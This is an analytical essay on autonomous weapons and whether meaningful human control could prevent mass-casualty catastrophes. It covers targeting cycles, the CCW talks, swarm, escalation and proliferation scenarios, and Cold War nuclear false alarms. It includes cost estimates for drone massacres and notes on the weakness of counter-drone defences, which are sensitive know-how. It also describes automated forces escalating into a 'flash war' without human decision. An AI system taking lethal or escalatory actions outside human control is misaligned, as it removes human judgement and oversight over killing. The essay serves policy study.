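# Meaningful human control of weapons: can it prevent a catastrophe?

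## What is a weapon that selects its own targets, and what is human control of it?

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Meaningful human control is the proposal that a person should make or effectively govern every decision to use lethal force. Governments have discussed the two together for more than a decade, mainly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In November 2026, the treaty's review conference extended the talks by two years and left open whether the result will be legally binding, the Turkish outlet Anews reported.

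Most arguments for human control of weapons concern ordinary warfare. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), worries about harm to civilians and soldiers and about compliance with the law of war, though it also lists the danger of conflict escalation. A bolder claim is that requiring human control could prevent deaths on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war. Judging that claim requires knowing how these weapons work, because "human control" can mean anything from a person approving every shot to a person having switched the weapon on a week earlier.

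### From detection to impact

The US Navy's Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles. It entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. Suppose a missile is flying towards the ship.

| Step | What happens | What a person can do there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation | The crew switches the gun to automatic | Limit the kind of target, the place and the time |
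| Detection | The radar picks up a moving object | Look at the same radar picture |
| Tracking | Software works out position, speed and course | Compare the track with other knowledge, such as friendly aircraft nearby |
| Identification | Software matches the measurements to a target profile | Confirm or reject the match |
| Selection | One matching object becomes the one to attack | Approve it, refuse it or pick another |
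| Firing | The gun shoots | Order a ceasefire, though shells already in the air are beyond recall |
| Impact and assessment | The radar shows whether the missile is still coming | Decide whether to go on |

The international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes Phalanx as running this cycle, from search to the check on whether the target is destroyed, without operator input. The software selects targets by comparing what the sensors detect with a target profile, a generalised description such as a radar signature plus a speed and a direction. The user therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which particular object or person will set off a strike, or exactly when and where it will happen. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) treats this as the central issue.

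People usually do much of the selecting before a weapon starts to search. In NATO's procedure for planned attacks, as Sari describes it, political leaders first decide which sets of targets staff may consider. Staff then nominate and research candidates, check that each is a lawful target, and rank the ones that pass. Before firing, the crew must confirm that what they have found is the target on the list. Unexpected targets go through the same filtering, but faster and with less paperwork. Sari expects autonomous weapons to take over only the last part of this process for the foreseeable future, though that is the part in which a particular truck or person gets hit.

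The word "select" is ambiguous, because an operator who types in "tanks" could be said to have selected the target. On that reading, no weapon selects its own targets and there is nothing to regulate. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) provisionally rejected that reading in December 2025. Under its *Rolling Text* (2025), a weapon can still count as autonomous when a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. In September 2026, according to an automatic and unofficial United Nations transcript, the group's chair distinguished between a specific group of targets and a category. If the people planning an attack have themselves picked out a particular enemy formation, that is a specific group of targets. If they have named a category, and the system works out which objects in that category to attack, the weapon falls within the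 definition. The US Department of Defense makes much the same distinction when it uses "semi-autonomous" for weapons meant to engage only targets or specific groups that an operator has selected.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual shorthand for a person's place in the cycle is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. A person is in the loop when the weapon cannot engage any target without their approval. A person is on the loop when the weapon can engage targets without approval, but the person supervises it and can stop it. People are out of the loop when no one can intervene after activation.

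The crew of a remotely piloted drone such as the Reaper controls its weapons. The UK government said in a parliamentary answer of November 2012 that every use of the Reaper's weapons depends on a command from the flight crew. *Killer Robots* (2013), by the British organisation Article 36, reproduces the answer. Under the ICRC's definition, neither automatic navigation, such as autopilot, nor the ability to lock on to a target that someone has already chosen makes a weapon autonomous.

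When Phalanx is in automatic mode, there is normally a sailor "on the loop" who can cancel or suspend an attack. The sailor has only a few seconds to do this, which may not be enough to decide sensibly. "On the loop" describes how a crew uses the gun, so the label changes if the crew changes the mode.

Loitering munitions circle over an area until they find a target, then dive into it. With some, an operator watches a video feed and chooses what to hit. Others can search and strike without further instruction, such as Israel's Harpy, which homes in on radar transmitters. An observer on the ground would have trouble telling which kind had exploded, and Anews notes that public information often doesn't establish how much people were involved in a given attack.

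A landmine's sensor is a pressure plate, its target profile is a weight, and the only human decision is a soldier's decision to lay it. The ICRC calls mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons, though narrower definitions might exclude them. Militaries have generally used other autonomous weapons more cautiously, against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with a supervisor who can intervene. They used mines with far less restraint, and the harm to civilians led states to write treaties against them. The ICRC sees caution eroding with other autonomous weapons too, as militaries invest in swarms, offensive loitering munitions and a wider range of targets.

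Decision-support systems fall outside the definition because they only propose or rank targets, and a person then decides whether to attack. Israel's Habsora, for example, reportedly cross-checks phone, imagery and location data and suggests targets to intelligence analysts. Sari adds that this kind of automation can reduce the human decision to confirming the system's suggestion, in which case the person is formally "in the loop" but exercises little judgement.

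### Autonomy without AI

A weapon can select its own targets without artificial intelligence. Existing air-defence systems with autonomous modes generally follow rules that an engineer can write and read. For example, a system might treat anything as a target if it is above a set speed, within a set distance and heading for the ship.

With machine learning, developers train a model on examples, such as thousands of images of tanks, and the model learns a rule for recognising targets. The rule is spread across numerical parameters, so nobody can simply read it off. A trained model can recognise targets in cluttered and changing surroundings where hand-written rules fail, which is why Sari expects autonomous targeting to spread to more kinds of target and place.

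The ICRC warns that users may be unable to understand, predict or explain what a machine-learning weapon does, and that the way it works can change after an attack has begun. It adds that swarms may develop group behaviour that a commander can predict only in terms of probabilities. It concludes that machine-learning weapons of this sort would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and so already unlawful.

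That conclusion seems too broad if it is applied to every weapon that contains a trained model. Developers can freeze a model before launch so that it does not keep learning in flight. Commanders have also always fired weapons without knowing their exact effects, as Article 36 (2016) concedes in a background paper for the Geneva talks. Situations unlike the training data are still a worry, because people cannot list in advance the cases in which a rule will fail if nobody can read it.

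Even a weapon without complex software can be unpredictable. A landmine is a simple machine, but nobody can say who will step on it. Article 36 argues that predictability depends on both the weapon and its surroundings, so in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer running time mean less control. But a large stretch of open sea may be easier to understand than a small area on land. In war, an enemy also tries to make the weapon fail by hacking it, feeding its sensors false signals or setting out decoys. For this reason, the ICRC considers these systems inherently less reliable in combat than in peacetime.

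### What the law of war asks

Existing law applies to autonomous weapons. The law of war, which lawyers call international humanitarian law, places three basic duties on anyone who attacks.

- Distinction: attack only fighters and military objects. Civilians are off limits unless and for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting, and so are soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight.
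- Proportionality: do not attack if the civilian harm to be expected is excessive compared with the military advantage.
- Precautions: do everything feasible to check what the target is, choose means that spare civilians, and call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Some states, including Turkey, have not joined it, but Sari notes that the duty to verify a target also binds states as customary law.

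These duties fall on people. The protocol addresses its rules on precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the judgements involved depend heavily on context. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he means to help the enemy, he is taking part in hostilities and soldiers may attack him while he does it. If he means to sell them for profit, he remains protected. The two cases would look the same on camera. An incoming missile does not raise this problem, because it is a military object by nature and will still be one seconds later. This largely explains why navies have been comfortable with Phalanx.

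None of the three duties limits the number of attacks. They apply to each attack separately, so it matters what counts as one attack and when a person has to judge it.

### Three moments of decision

A commander who wants to stop enemy armour from reaching a town could have an operator watch a video feed and approve each tank as a target before a drone strikes it. This is individual approval, the strictest form of human control.

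Alternatively, the commander could approve an attack limited to armoured vehicles on a particular stretch of road for the next twenty minutes. Several drones might then hit several tanks based on one decision, made by someone who knows the road and has reason to think no school bus is on it.

Or the commander could send the drones on an overnight mission across the whole district to hit anything that matches the profile of an armoured vehicle. A supervisor may be "on the loop" whether the drones are covering the road or the district, so the term is little help in judging how much the commander's original decision covered.

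Individual approval is the only form of control that limits the number of strikes to the number of human decisions. It does not limit the number of deaths, since one large enough warhead can kill a city's population. With mission activation, one decision can lead to a strike on every matching target until the munitions run out. Any mass killing by small autonomous weapons would have to rely on one decision releasing many strikes.

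The law does not clearly define where a limited attack ends and an open-ended mission begins. Additional Protocol I defines an attack as any act of violence against the enemy, even in defence, and this definition sets no limit on size or duration. The group Article 36 accepts that one attack may include several strikes on several objects. But it fears that autonomy will expand what counts as one attack from a skirmish to an operation and eventually to a campaign, until a single legal judgement covers all the violence of a war.

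The ICRC prevents this stretching by counting each selection and engagement of a specific person or object as a separate attack that begins when the weapon is activated. At launch, the commander in the example would have to be satisfied that every strike the drones might carry out that night would be lawful, whatever triggered it. The ICRC says this is possible only under strict limits on targets and surroundings, and an overnight search of a populated district would be hard to conduct within those limits.

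Sari disagrees about the timing. He argues that the duty to verify applies to the actual object under attack, so nobody can fully meet it at activation, when that object is still unknown. The duty remains until someone or something has identified the target. Both Sari and the ICRC start from the fact that the person who launches the weapon does not know what it will hit. The ICRC infers that this person must constrain the weapon enough that not knowing no longer matters. Sari's view leaves part of the checking until after launch, which raises the question of how much of it a machine may do.

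### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate in April 2013 in *Killer Robots*, by Article 36, a British non-profit that works against unnecessary harm from weapons. Article 36 was responding to the British government. A defence minister had just told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had said that letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors would be only "a small technical step", and would be legal if the system properly assessed the legal principles and met the rules of engagement.

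Article 36 saw that both statements could be true, because someone sets some parameters for every weapon. A requirement for "human control" alone therefore excludes no weapon. The group asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks, and outlined the information, positive human action and accountability this would require. Article 36 raised the question in Geneva in November 2013, in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013).

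The organisation Article 36 shares its name with a provision of the treaty Additional Protocol I, which requires a state to check, when it develops or acquires a new weapon, whether international law would forbid its use. This review examines a type of weapon, usually before it enters service, whereas meaningful human control concerns what people know and do each time they use the weapon. The organisation doubts that such reviews would be enough for autonomous weapons, because if these weapons broaden the notion of an attack, they weaken the test that reviewers apply.

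Critics have complained that "meaningful" is vague. Article 36 replied in 2016 that it chose the word to mark a threshold that governments would have to define, and that "appropriate" or "effective" would be just as vague until they defined it. It did say that force applied by a machine with no human control is widely regarded as unacceptable, and that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, is not in control.

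A more practical difficulty is that the phrase has become ambiguous. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that people had dropped the ending "over individual attacks", so the phrase could mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over attacks. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), for instance, applies it to the selection and engagement of targets. Merel Ekelhof objects in *Autonomous weapons* (2018) that the discussion focuses too narrowly on one operator and one weapon at the time of use, and assumes that people control today's weapons. The NATO procedure supports her objection, since much of the human judgement in it comes long before anyone fires a weapon.

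Governments have used this latitude in interpreting human control. In September 2026 Turkey told the group of experts that "control and human judgment" in the group's text should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Under that reading, control could consist entirely of limits someone set before launch.

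## How could weapons without human control kill on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war?

Turkey interprets human control to include setting limits before launch, however many strikes follow. People who fear a catastrophe have described three ways it could happen. A few people could carry out a massacre with a huge number of weapons, automated forces could turn a crisis into a war that nobody chose, or the weapons could spread to armed groups. For comparison, the World Health Organization estimates that the Covid-19 pandemic led to about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. A large nuclear war would probably kill between one and seven billion people in its first year, according to Anthony Aguirre's *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020).

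### A massacre carried out by a few people

In November 2017, the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which biscuit-sized drones use facial recognition to find people and shoot them in the head. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist behind the film, said he wanted to show that autonomous weapons turn into weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want". The defence analyst Zachary Kallenborn (2020) quotes him in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*

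Aguirre, who works at the same institute, develops the idea by comparing the number of people killed with the number needed to kill them. With guns, tanks and aircraft, deaths rise roughly in proportion to the number of people taking part. He counts a weapon as a weapon of mass destruction if it lets one person cause many deaths with little support from others, and he thinks some autonomous weapons that target people would qualify.

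He imagines a small drone made of a bullet and smartphone parts that costs $100 in bulk. If half of the drones kill someone, each death takes two drones, or $200. He doubles this to cover delivery, so 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million. That is within his price range for a single nuclear warhead, and a nuclear programme costs billions before it produces one. He thinks the 200,000 drones needed could fit in a 40-foot shipping container. Each would have about as much space as a soft-drink can, with no room left for packaging or launchers.

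Aguirre's 50% success rate is a guess, and a lot depends on it. *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites Reuters for Vladimir Putin's statement that Russia made 1.5 million drones in a year. At Aguirre's rate, those drones would kill 750,000 people, far more than any credible estimate of Ukrainian deaths. The comparison is rough, because many of the drones only carry cameras, and soldiers dig in, shoot back and jam signals. Civilians caught by surprise would be much easier to kill. But even at Aguirre's rate, a death toll like Covid-19's would take 30 million drones, or twenty years of Russian production at that pace.

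*Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* lists conditions under which autonomous weapons would become a global catastrophic risk. Drones would have to cost less than a dollar each, defences against them would have to fall behind, and militaries would have to adopt swarms as a strategic weapon for killing civilians. General-purpose AI would also have to lag behind narrower AI and manufacturing. According to the paper, drone swarms alone probably could not threaten humanity's survival.

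Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, responded to the film a month later in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He accepted that the technology existed but rejected the film's scenario, which he said assumes that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that nothing can stop the drones, that governments can't keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can organise large coordinated attacks. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes this list, along with Scharre's remark that "something as simple as chicken wire" could defeat the drones in the film.

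Kallenborn expects civilians to have little or no protection from drones, although he describes many defences, including nets, machine guns, lasers, microwaves and jammers, and cites a count of 537 counter-drone systems on the market. Chicken wire, for example, would protect a window but not a crowd leaving a stadium. Jamming is also less useful against autonomous weapons, because it often works by cutting the link between a drone and its operator, which an autonomous drone doesn't need. Nicholas Weaver, a researcher writing for the legal site Lawfare, calls defending cities "a hard research problem", partly because police can't carry secret military equipment around in their cars.

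Payload is a harder limit to overcome. Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer note in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) that small drones can carry a few hundred grams at most. That is enough to kill a person or damage an antenna, but not to bring down a building. Larger drones can carry larger bombs, but they cost more and ordinary anti-aircraft weapons can hit them. Kallenborn writes that 10,000 drones armed with large bombs and missiles would pass almost any threshold for mass casualties. They would also outnumber the US Air Force's aircraft, so only a major state could build and supply such a force. In a later chapter, *Swarming Drones*, he writes that sustaining swarms requires a strong industrial base.

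Kallenborn concludes that armed, fully autonomous swarms are weapons of mass destruction because they can kill large numbers of people and can't yet reliably tell civilians from soldiers. But that label covers a very wide range of weapons, including chemical weapons, which by his figures killed about 90,000 people in the whole of the First World War. He rates swarms as less lethal than traditional weapons of mass destruction, and as a poor deterrent compared with nuclear weapons because there are so many ways to stop them.

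A state that set out to massacre an undefended population with drones could plausibly kill thousands or even tens of thousands of people. It might also find the method tempting. Aguirre points out that drones, unlike a nuclear bomb, would leave a city standing and could pick out people by ethnicity, language or clothing, which might help the killers justify the killing. Kallenborn also warns of genocidal use. Neither shows how such an attack would kill millions.

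### What individual approval would change

Suppose an attacker has 10,000 drones and a person has to approve each strike. The figures below are illustrative and leave out breaks, lost connections and the time it takes to find a target.

| Time per approval | Operator-hours for 10,000 approvals | Operators needed to finish in one hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 seconds | about 83 | 84 |
| 10 minutes | about 1,667 | 1,667 |

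Most governments could find 84 people to click through a list of targets, each approving 120 killings an hour. It would be much harder to find 1,667 people willing to spend ten minutes looking at each person they were about to kill, and who would all keep quiet about it. Individual approval therefore slows a massacre only if the operators exercise real judgement.

Militaries have reasons to let weapons attack with only a quick human approval, or with none. Kallenborn thinks it would be infeasible to have an operator for every attack drone in a swarm of tens or hundreds of thousands, so he expects very large swarms to choose their own targets. Drones that need a person's approval also depend on a radio link and an operator, and the enemy can attack the link or kill the operator.

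A government that intended a massacre would not obey a rule requiring human approval for each strike. The rule could prevent such a massacre only by persuading states, much earlier, not to build and stockpile weapons that can strike people without approval. It could also help in a less extreme case, where a commander doesn't intend a massacre but sends a swarm into a city with a target profile that fits far too many people. A person checking each target might notice the mistake after the first few, whereas an unsupervised swarm would repeat it until the munitions ran out.

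### A war that nobody chose

Unintended escalation is the most direct way these weapons could cause deaths on the scale of a nuclear war. It could lead countries to use the nuclear weapons they already have, so small drones would not have to do most of the killing. Altmann and Sauer, a physicist and a political scientist, describe how two automated forces could start fighting by accident, roughly as follows.

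1. Two states in a severe crisis station swarms close to each other.
2. A remote operator's command takes up to a few seconds to arrive, and thinking takes minutes. Either delay could mean losing the swarm, so both sides let their software react by itself.
3. One side's sensors register something that looks like an attack. It might be sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame, an abrupt move by the other side's drones, or a fault.
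4. The software has a fraction of a second to dodge or shoot back. Drones that wait may be destroyed before they can fire, so the designers have a reason to make the software shoot.
5. The other side's software detects gunfire, which this time is real, and returns it.
6. More drones join in on both sides before anyone has checked the original signal.

Nobody can test this interaction in advance, because neither side has access to the other's software. Each program may behave as its designers intended. Altmann and Sauer compare it to two sellers' pricing programs on Amazon, which in April 2011 raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million before one of the sellers noticed. One program repeatedly set its price slightly below the other's, while the other set its price about 27% above the first's, so each adjustment pushed both prices up.

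In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped to send US share prices plunging, and the exchange's circuit breakers paused trading. Altmann and Sauer point out that a stock market has an authority that can impose such a pause on everyone, whereas international politics does not. Scharre likewise told the podcast 80,000 Hours that there is no good way to call a timeout in a "flash war", in which autonomous weapons escalate a conflict faster than people can respond.

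*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. The players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve, so people were deliberately giving up control as part of the contest. An exploratory game like this shows that such escalation is conceivable, but not how often it would happen in a real crisis.

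Aguirre adds that designers may have good reason to make the problem worse. Commanders want to predict what their own weapons will do, but an enemy who can predict it too can exploit it. Making a weapon harder for the enemy to predict will probably also make it harder for its own side to predict.

He also tries to weigh the danger of escalation against the lives of the soldiers machines would replace. Suppose using machines saves *N* soldiers but raises the probability of a nuclear war by *d*, and the war would kill *W* people. The machines save lives on balance only if *N* is greater than *d* × *W*. If *N* is 50,000 and *W* is one billion, they lose more lives than they save on balance when they raise the probability by more than 1 in 20,000.

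The arithmetic is sound, but nobody has a reliable estimate of *d*. It might be negative in some cases, for example if dependable automatic defences made a government less anxious to strike first. Altmann and Sauer give reasons to expect the opposite. Swarms could attack missile launchers, command centres, antennas and perhaps submarines. An attacker might have little confidence that this would destroy an enemy's whole nuclear force, but the possibility would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous.

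This scenario has limits. Altmann and Sauer say the loop needs automated forces on both sides. Missiles and aircraft also take time to travel. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre estimates that missiles might need 20 minutes to arrive, that an exchange of missiles would take several hours, and that even a lightning invasion would take days. He makes an exception for cyberspace, where an attack can take effect in seconds and where he expects people to have to hand over control much sooner. On land, at sea and in the air, a "flash war" might start in a second and still leave leaders hours to stop it, though they would have to do so after taking losses and without knowing whether the other side had meant to attack.

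Individual human approval would break the chain at step 4, but only if both sides complied and neither made an exception for self-defence. That is a lot to assume, because governments have accepted automatic defence more readily than any other use of autonomy. The restrictions on targets that humanitarian organisations want would not break the chain. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to things that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. Both rules would allow two swarms of military drones to shoot at each other over the sea. These restrictions make sense as protection for civilians, but a treaty meant to prevent escalation would also need to cover weapons that fight other weapons.

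Autonomous weapons might also make governments more willing to start wars, because fewer of their own soldiers would die. *Position: AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) makes this argument, as do Altmann and Sauer. A requirement for human control would do little to reduce this risk, since remotely piloted drones also keep soldiers out of danger.

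### Spread to armed groups

To build a nuclear weapon, a state needs ores and specialised equipment such as centrifuges, which inspectors can look for. Autonomy is mostly software, which people can copy or steal. Much of the hardware comes from civilian markets, where laser sensors for self-driving cars fell from five-figure prices to a few hundred dollars. Altmann and Sauer judged in 2017 that someone could already convert a remotely controlled armed drone to fire whenever software recognised a simple pattern. Scharre agreed about crude weapons, saying in an op-ed quoted by Mind Matters that nothing can keep terrorists from getting the technology to turn hobby drones into simple autonomous weapons.

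Armed groups already use drones. Kallenborn reports that the Islamic State carried out more than 100 drone attacks in a single month during the battle for Mosul. In January 2018, 13 drones made of plywood and tape attacked two Russian bases in Syria. Russia said it had stopped them all without injuries. The group that claimed responsibility said it had destroyed an air-defence launcher, a claim Kallenborn could not confirm. He knew of no armed group that had built a true swarm, in which drones communicate and adjust to one another, and he considers building one a significant technical challenge for them.

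A treaty between states can't do much about small attacks with home-made weapons, because the parts are on open sale and the users don't obey treaties. A prohibition could help prevent massacres with thousands of drones by reducing the number of such weapons that states make. An armed group would probably have to get that many effective drones from a state, through a sale, a gift or a theft. The ICRC lists criminal and terrorist use among its reasons for prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people. Anews reported that the UN human rights office warned before the November 2026 conference that armed groups and criminal organisations would find these weapons increasingly easy to get unless states prohibited them.

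Terrorists could also kill many people with only a few drones if they chose the right target. Kallenborn mentions flying drones into the engines of an airliner, or breaking open gas containers at a chemical plant near a town. Neither attack requires autonomy, because a person could fly the drones by remote control. Security at the airport or the plant would therefore be better protection than requiring human control.

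An armed group might also start a war by killing one person. Altmann and Sauer expect small autonomous drones to offer new ways to assassinate political and military leaders, and Aguirre argues that killers who don't have to be present are at less risk of being injured or caught. If a head of government were killed during a crisis, other governments might not know who was responsible. The death toll would then depend on how those governments reacted, and no longer on whether a human controlled the assassin's weapon.

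### Why a pandemic is different

The number of drones that someone builds and launches limits how many people a swarm can kill, because drones can't make more drones and their batteries and explosives run out. A contagious pathogen reproduces in its victims, so one infected person can start an outbreak that kills millions. Even people who see swarms as weapons of mass destruction recognise this difference. START's *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, an announcement of a talk by Kallenborn at a terrorism research centre, compares swarms with chemical weapons, "non-contagious biological weapons" and possibly low-yield nuclear weapons.

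The difference matters for human control because, once someone has released a contagious agent, nobody can approve each infection, restrict the outbreak to an area or stop it after an hour. Even long deliberation before the release would not give a person control over the result.

The law of war already prohibits indiscriminate attacks. Under Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, these include attacks by any method whose effects the attacker can't limit as the protocol requires. An attack with a self-spreading disease would break this rule whoever authorised it. The elements that the group of experts drafted in 2026 apply much the same rule to autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC's working paper, they prohibit use where the effects of an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires.

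The sensible rule for contagious weapons is therefore a complete ban, which most states accepted long ago. Human control is useful for weapons whose effects a person can govern, if the weapon's design allows control and there is enough time to exercise it. Landmines fall between the two, because they don't multiply but can keep killing for decades after the war ends.

Most pandemics have nothing to do with weapons. Natural outbreaks begin when a pathogen passes from animals to people or changes into a more dangerous form, and no rule about the use of force could prevent that. Such a rule could not prevent laboratory accidents either. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, although nobody had decided to attack. Preventing such accidents depends on laboratory safety and on whether states run weapons programmes at all.

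Human control also can't stop people from deliberately committing atrocities. In Rwanda in 1994, killers murdered at least half a million people in about a hundred days, many of them at close range with machetes. Aguirre is right that mass killing with ordinary weapons takes many participants, which is an obstacle for a lone fanatic or a small conspiracy. It was much less of an obstacle for the organisers in Rwanda, who had officials, soldiers, militias and a radio station to help them recruit.

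## Have human decisions prevented nuclear war, and would they still?

The organisers of the Rwandan genocide had little trouble finding people willing to kill. But supporters of human control over nuclear weapons point to people who held back, above all two Soviet officers, Vasily Arkhipov in 1962 and Stanislav Petrov in 1983. American officers also faced a false alarm in 1979. In each case someone could have taken a step towards nuclear war and didn't. It is less clear how much that step would have mattered, or whether a machine would have taken it.

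### A torpedo near Cuba

In October 1962 the US Navy was blockading Cuba, where the Soviet Union had secretly stationed nuclear missiles. On 27 October American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. One nearly hit the hull by accident, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Near Disaster in ’62 Missile Crisis Comes to Light*. The Americans did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, according to Burr and Blanton's *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2002). Washington had told Moscow what the charges would mean, but the crew apparently never got the message. Soviet submarines near the blockade were also suffering extreme temperatures and equipment breakdowns, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a Washington research group that publishes declassified records.

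Accounts of what happened on board differ. Vadim Orlov, a communications officer, recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have started and furiously ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo. Orlov said Savitsky then calmed down, consulted the political officer and Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface. In a 1997 talk in Moscow, Arkhipov said the danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when an American plane's searchlights blinded the men on the bridge. He said the captain might have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and once the submarine was underwater, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at them or around them.

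According to an account posted by the National Security Archive, Arkhipov played down both his own role and how close the captain, Savitsky, came to firing the torpedo. The Archive still reads the talk as implicit confirmation that Savitsky could have used it that night.

Thomas Blanton, the archive's director, gave the story its popular form in 2002, when he told reporters that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world" (Lawrence Journal-World, *Papers*). In the usual retelling, three officers had to agree before firing, and only Arkhipov voted no. Orlov, however, recalled a consultation rather than a vote, and former officers disagree about what their orders allowed.

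Arkhipov may well have steadied Savitsky, the exhausted captain. He saved the world only if Savitsky would have fired without him and Kennedy would have responded with nuclear weapons. Both are plausible, but nobody can establish either.

### The alarm of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, showed a large Soviet strike on its way. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, American missile crews went to their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. Six minutes later, satellites had still not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided against retaliation.

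Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) quotes the best-known version, from the memoir of Robert Gates, a later defence secretary. Gates had heard the story from Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. At three in the morning Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, rang to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were coming. He rang again to say the number was 2,200. Brzezinski was about to phone Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing.

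Parts of this are uncertain. The Union of Concerned Scientists blames a technician who put a training tape into a live computer, whereas the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* gives the apparent cause as routine testing of an overworked computer system. These may describe the same mistake. The hour is harder to reconcile, because other accounts say the November alarm came well after people had started work. Gates may have merged two incidents, since a call in the middle of the night would better fit a false alarm of 3 June 1980, when a faulty chip made the number of incoming missiles shown on screens fluctuate.

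Neither version describes anyone defying the computer. By Gates's account, Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and he wanted confirmation that the bombers were taking off. Information from sensors unaffected by the computer's error stopped him.

Such alarms were fairly common. Five weeks earlier, Odom had taken a call about a missile supposedly launched from a submarine off Oregon. He told Brzezinski that the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, later wrote that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence".

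### Petrov's five missiles

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in the bunker near Moscow that monitored the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more, and rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he didn't trust the new system, and that ground radar showed nothing. He also admitted he had not been certain. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames.

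Petrov had no authority to launch anything, but he decided what to report to the advisers of those who did. His former commander, Yury Votintsev, made the story public in the 1990s, and much of the detail comes from Petrov's own interviews, so the documentary record is thinner than for 1979.

Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have launched on information from a single system. Russia had an interest in saying so, but some independent specialists also doubt that Soviet leaders would have acted on a warning of five missiles without radar confirmation. Still, those leaders feared a surprise attack and would have had only minutes to decide if Petrov had reported that the attack was real. He reported a false alarm, so we don't know what they would have done.

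### What three escapes can prove

We study these cases in a world where no crisis ended in nuclear war. If one had, few people would be left to study it or to collect accounts of officers who held back. This selection effect makes the record look more reassuring than it is.

Three cases are too few to show how reliably people prevent nuclear war. If each episode independently had a 63% chance of ending in nuclear war, all three would still end peacefully about one time in twenty, because 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is roughly 0.05. By the usual statistical standard, three peaceful outcomes therefore cannot rule out that people fail more often than they succeed. They are also consistent with a risk so small that war would have been avoided without the people credited with preventing it.

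People also created much of the danger. Soviet leaders chose to put missiles in Cuba, and American leaders chose to blockade the island. Soviet commanders sent submarines with nuclear torpedoes into the blockade, and American crews dropped explosives on one of them without knowing what it carried. If the training-tape account is right, human error caused the 1979 alarm. On 1 September 1983, less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, Soviet officers ordered a fighter to shoot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board.

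A fairer test is to ask what a machine would have done in each case. The answer depends heavily on the machine's design. Software that launched whenever satellites reported an attack would have been disastrous in 1983, but software that also required confirmation from radar would not have launched. Nor would it have launched in 1979 if it had checked other sensors. On B-59, the best safeguard might have been a lock on the torpedo that opened only with a code from Moscow, since fatigue and anger don't affect a lock.

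Petrov's reasoning is the best evidence for keeping people involved in these decisions. He considered why a government would start a war, which the satellite software did not assess. An engineer could afterwards turn that reasoning into a rule, such as ignoring attacks of fewer than ten missiles, but the next false alarm might show two hundred. A person might notice something the designers left out, but needs an independent source of information, a little time, and the freedom to say no.

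### What Perimeter left to people

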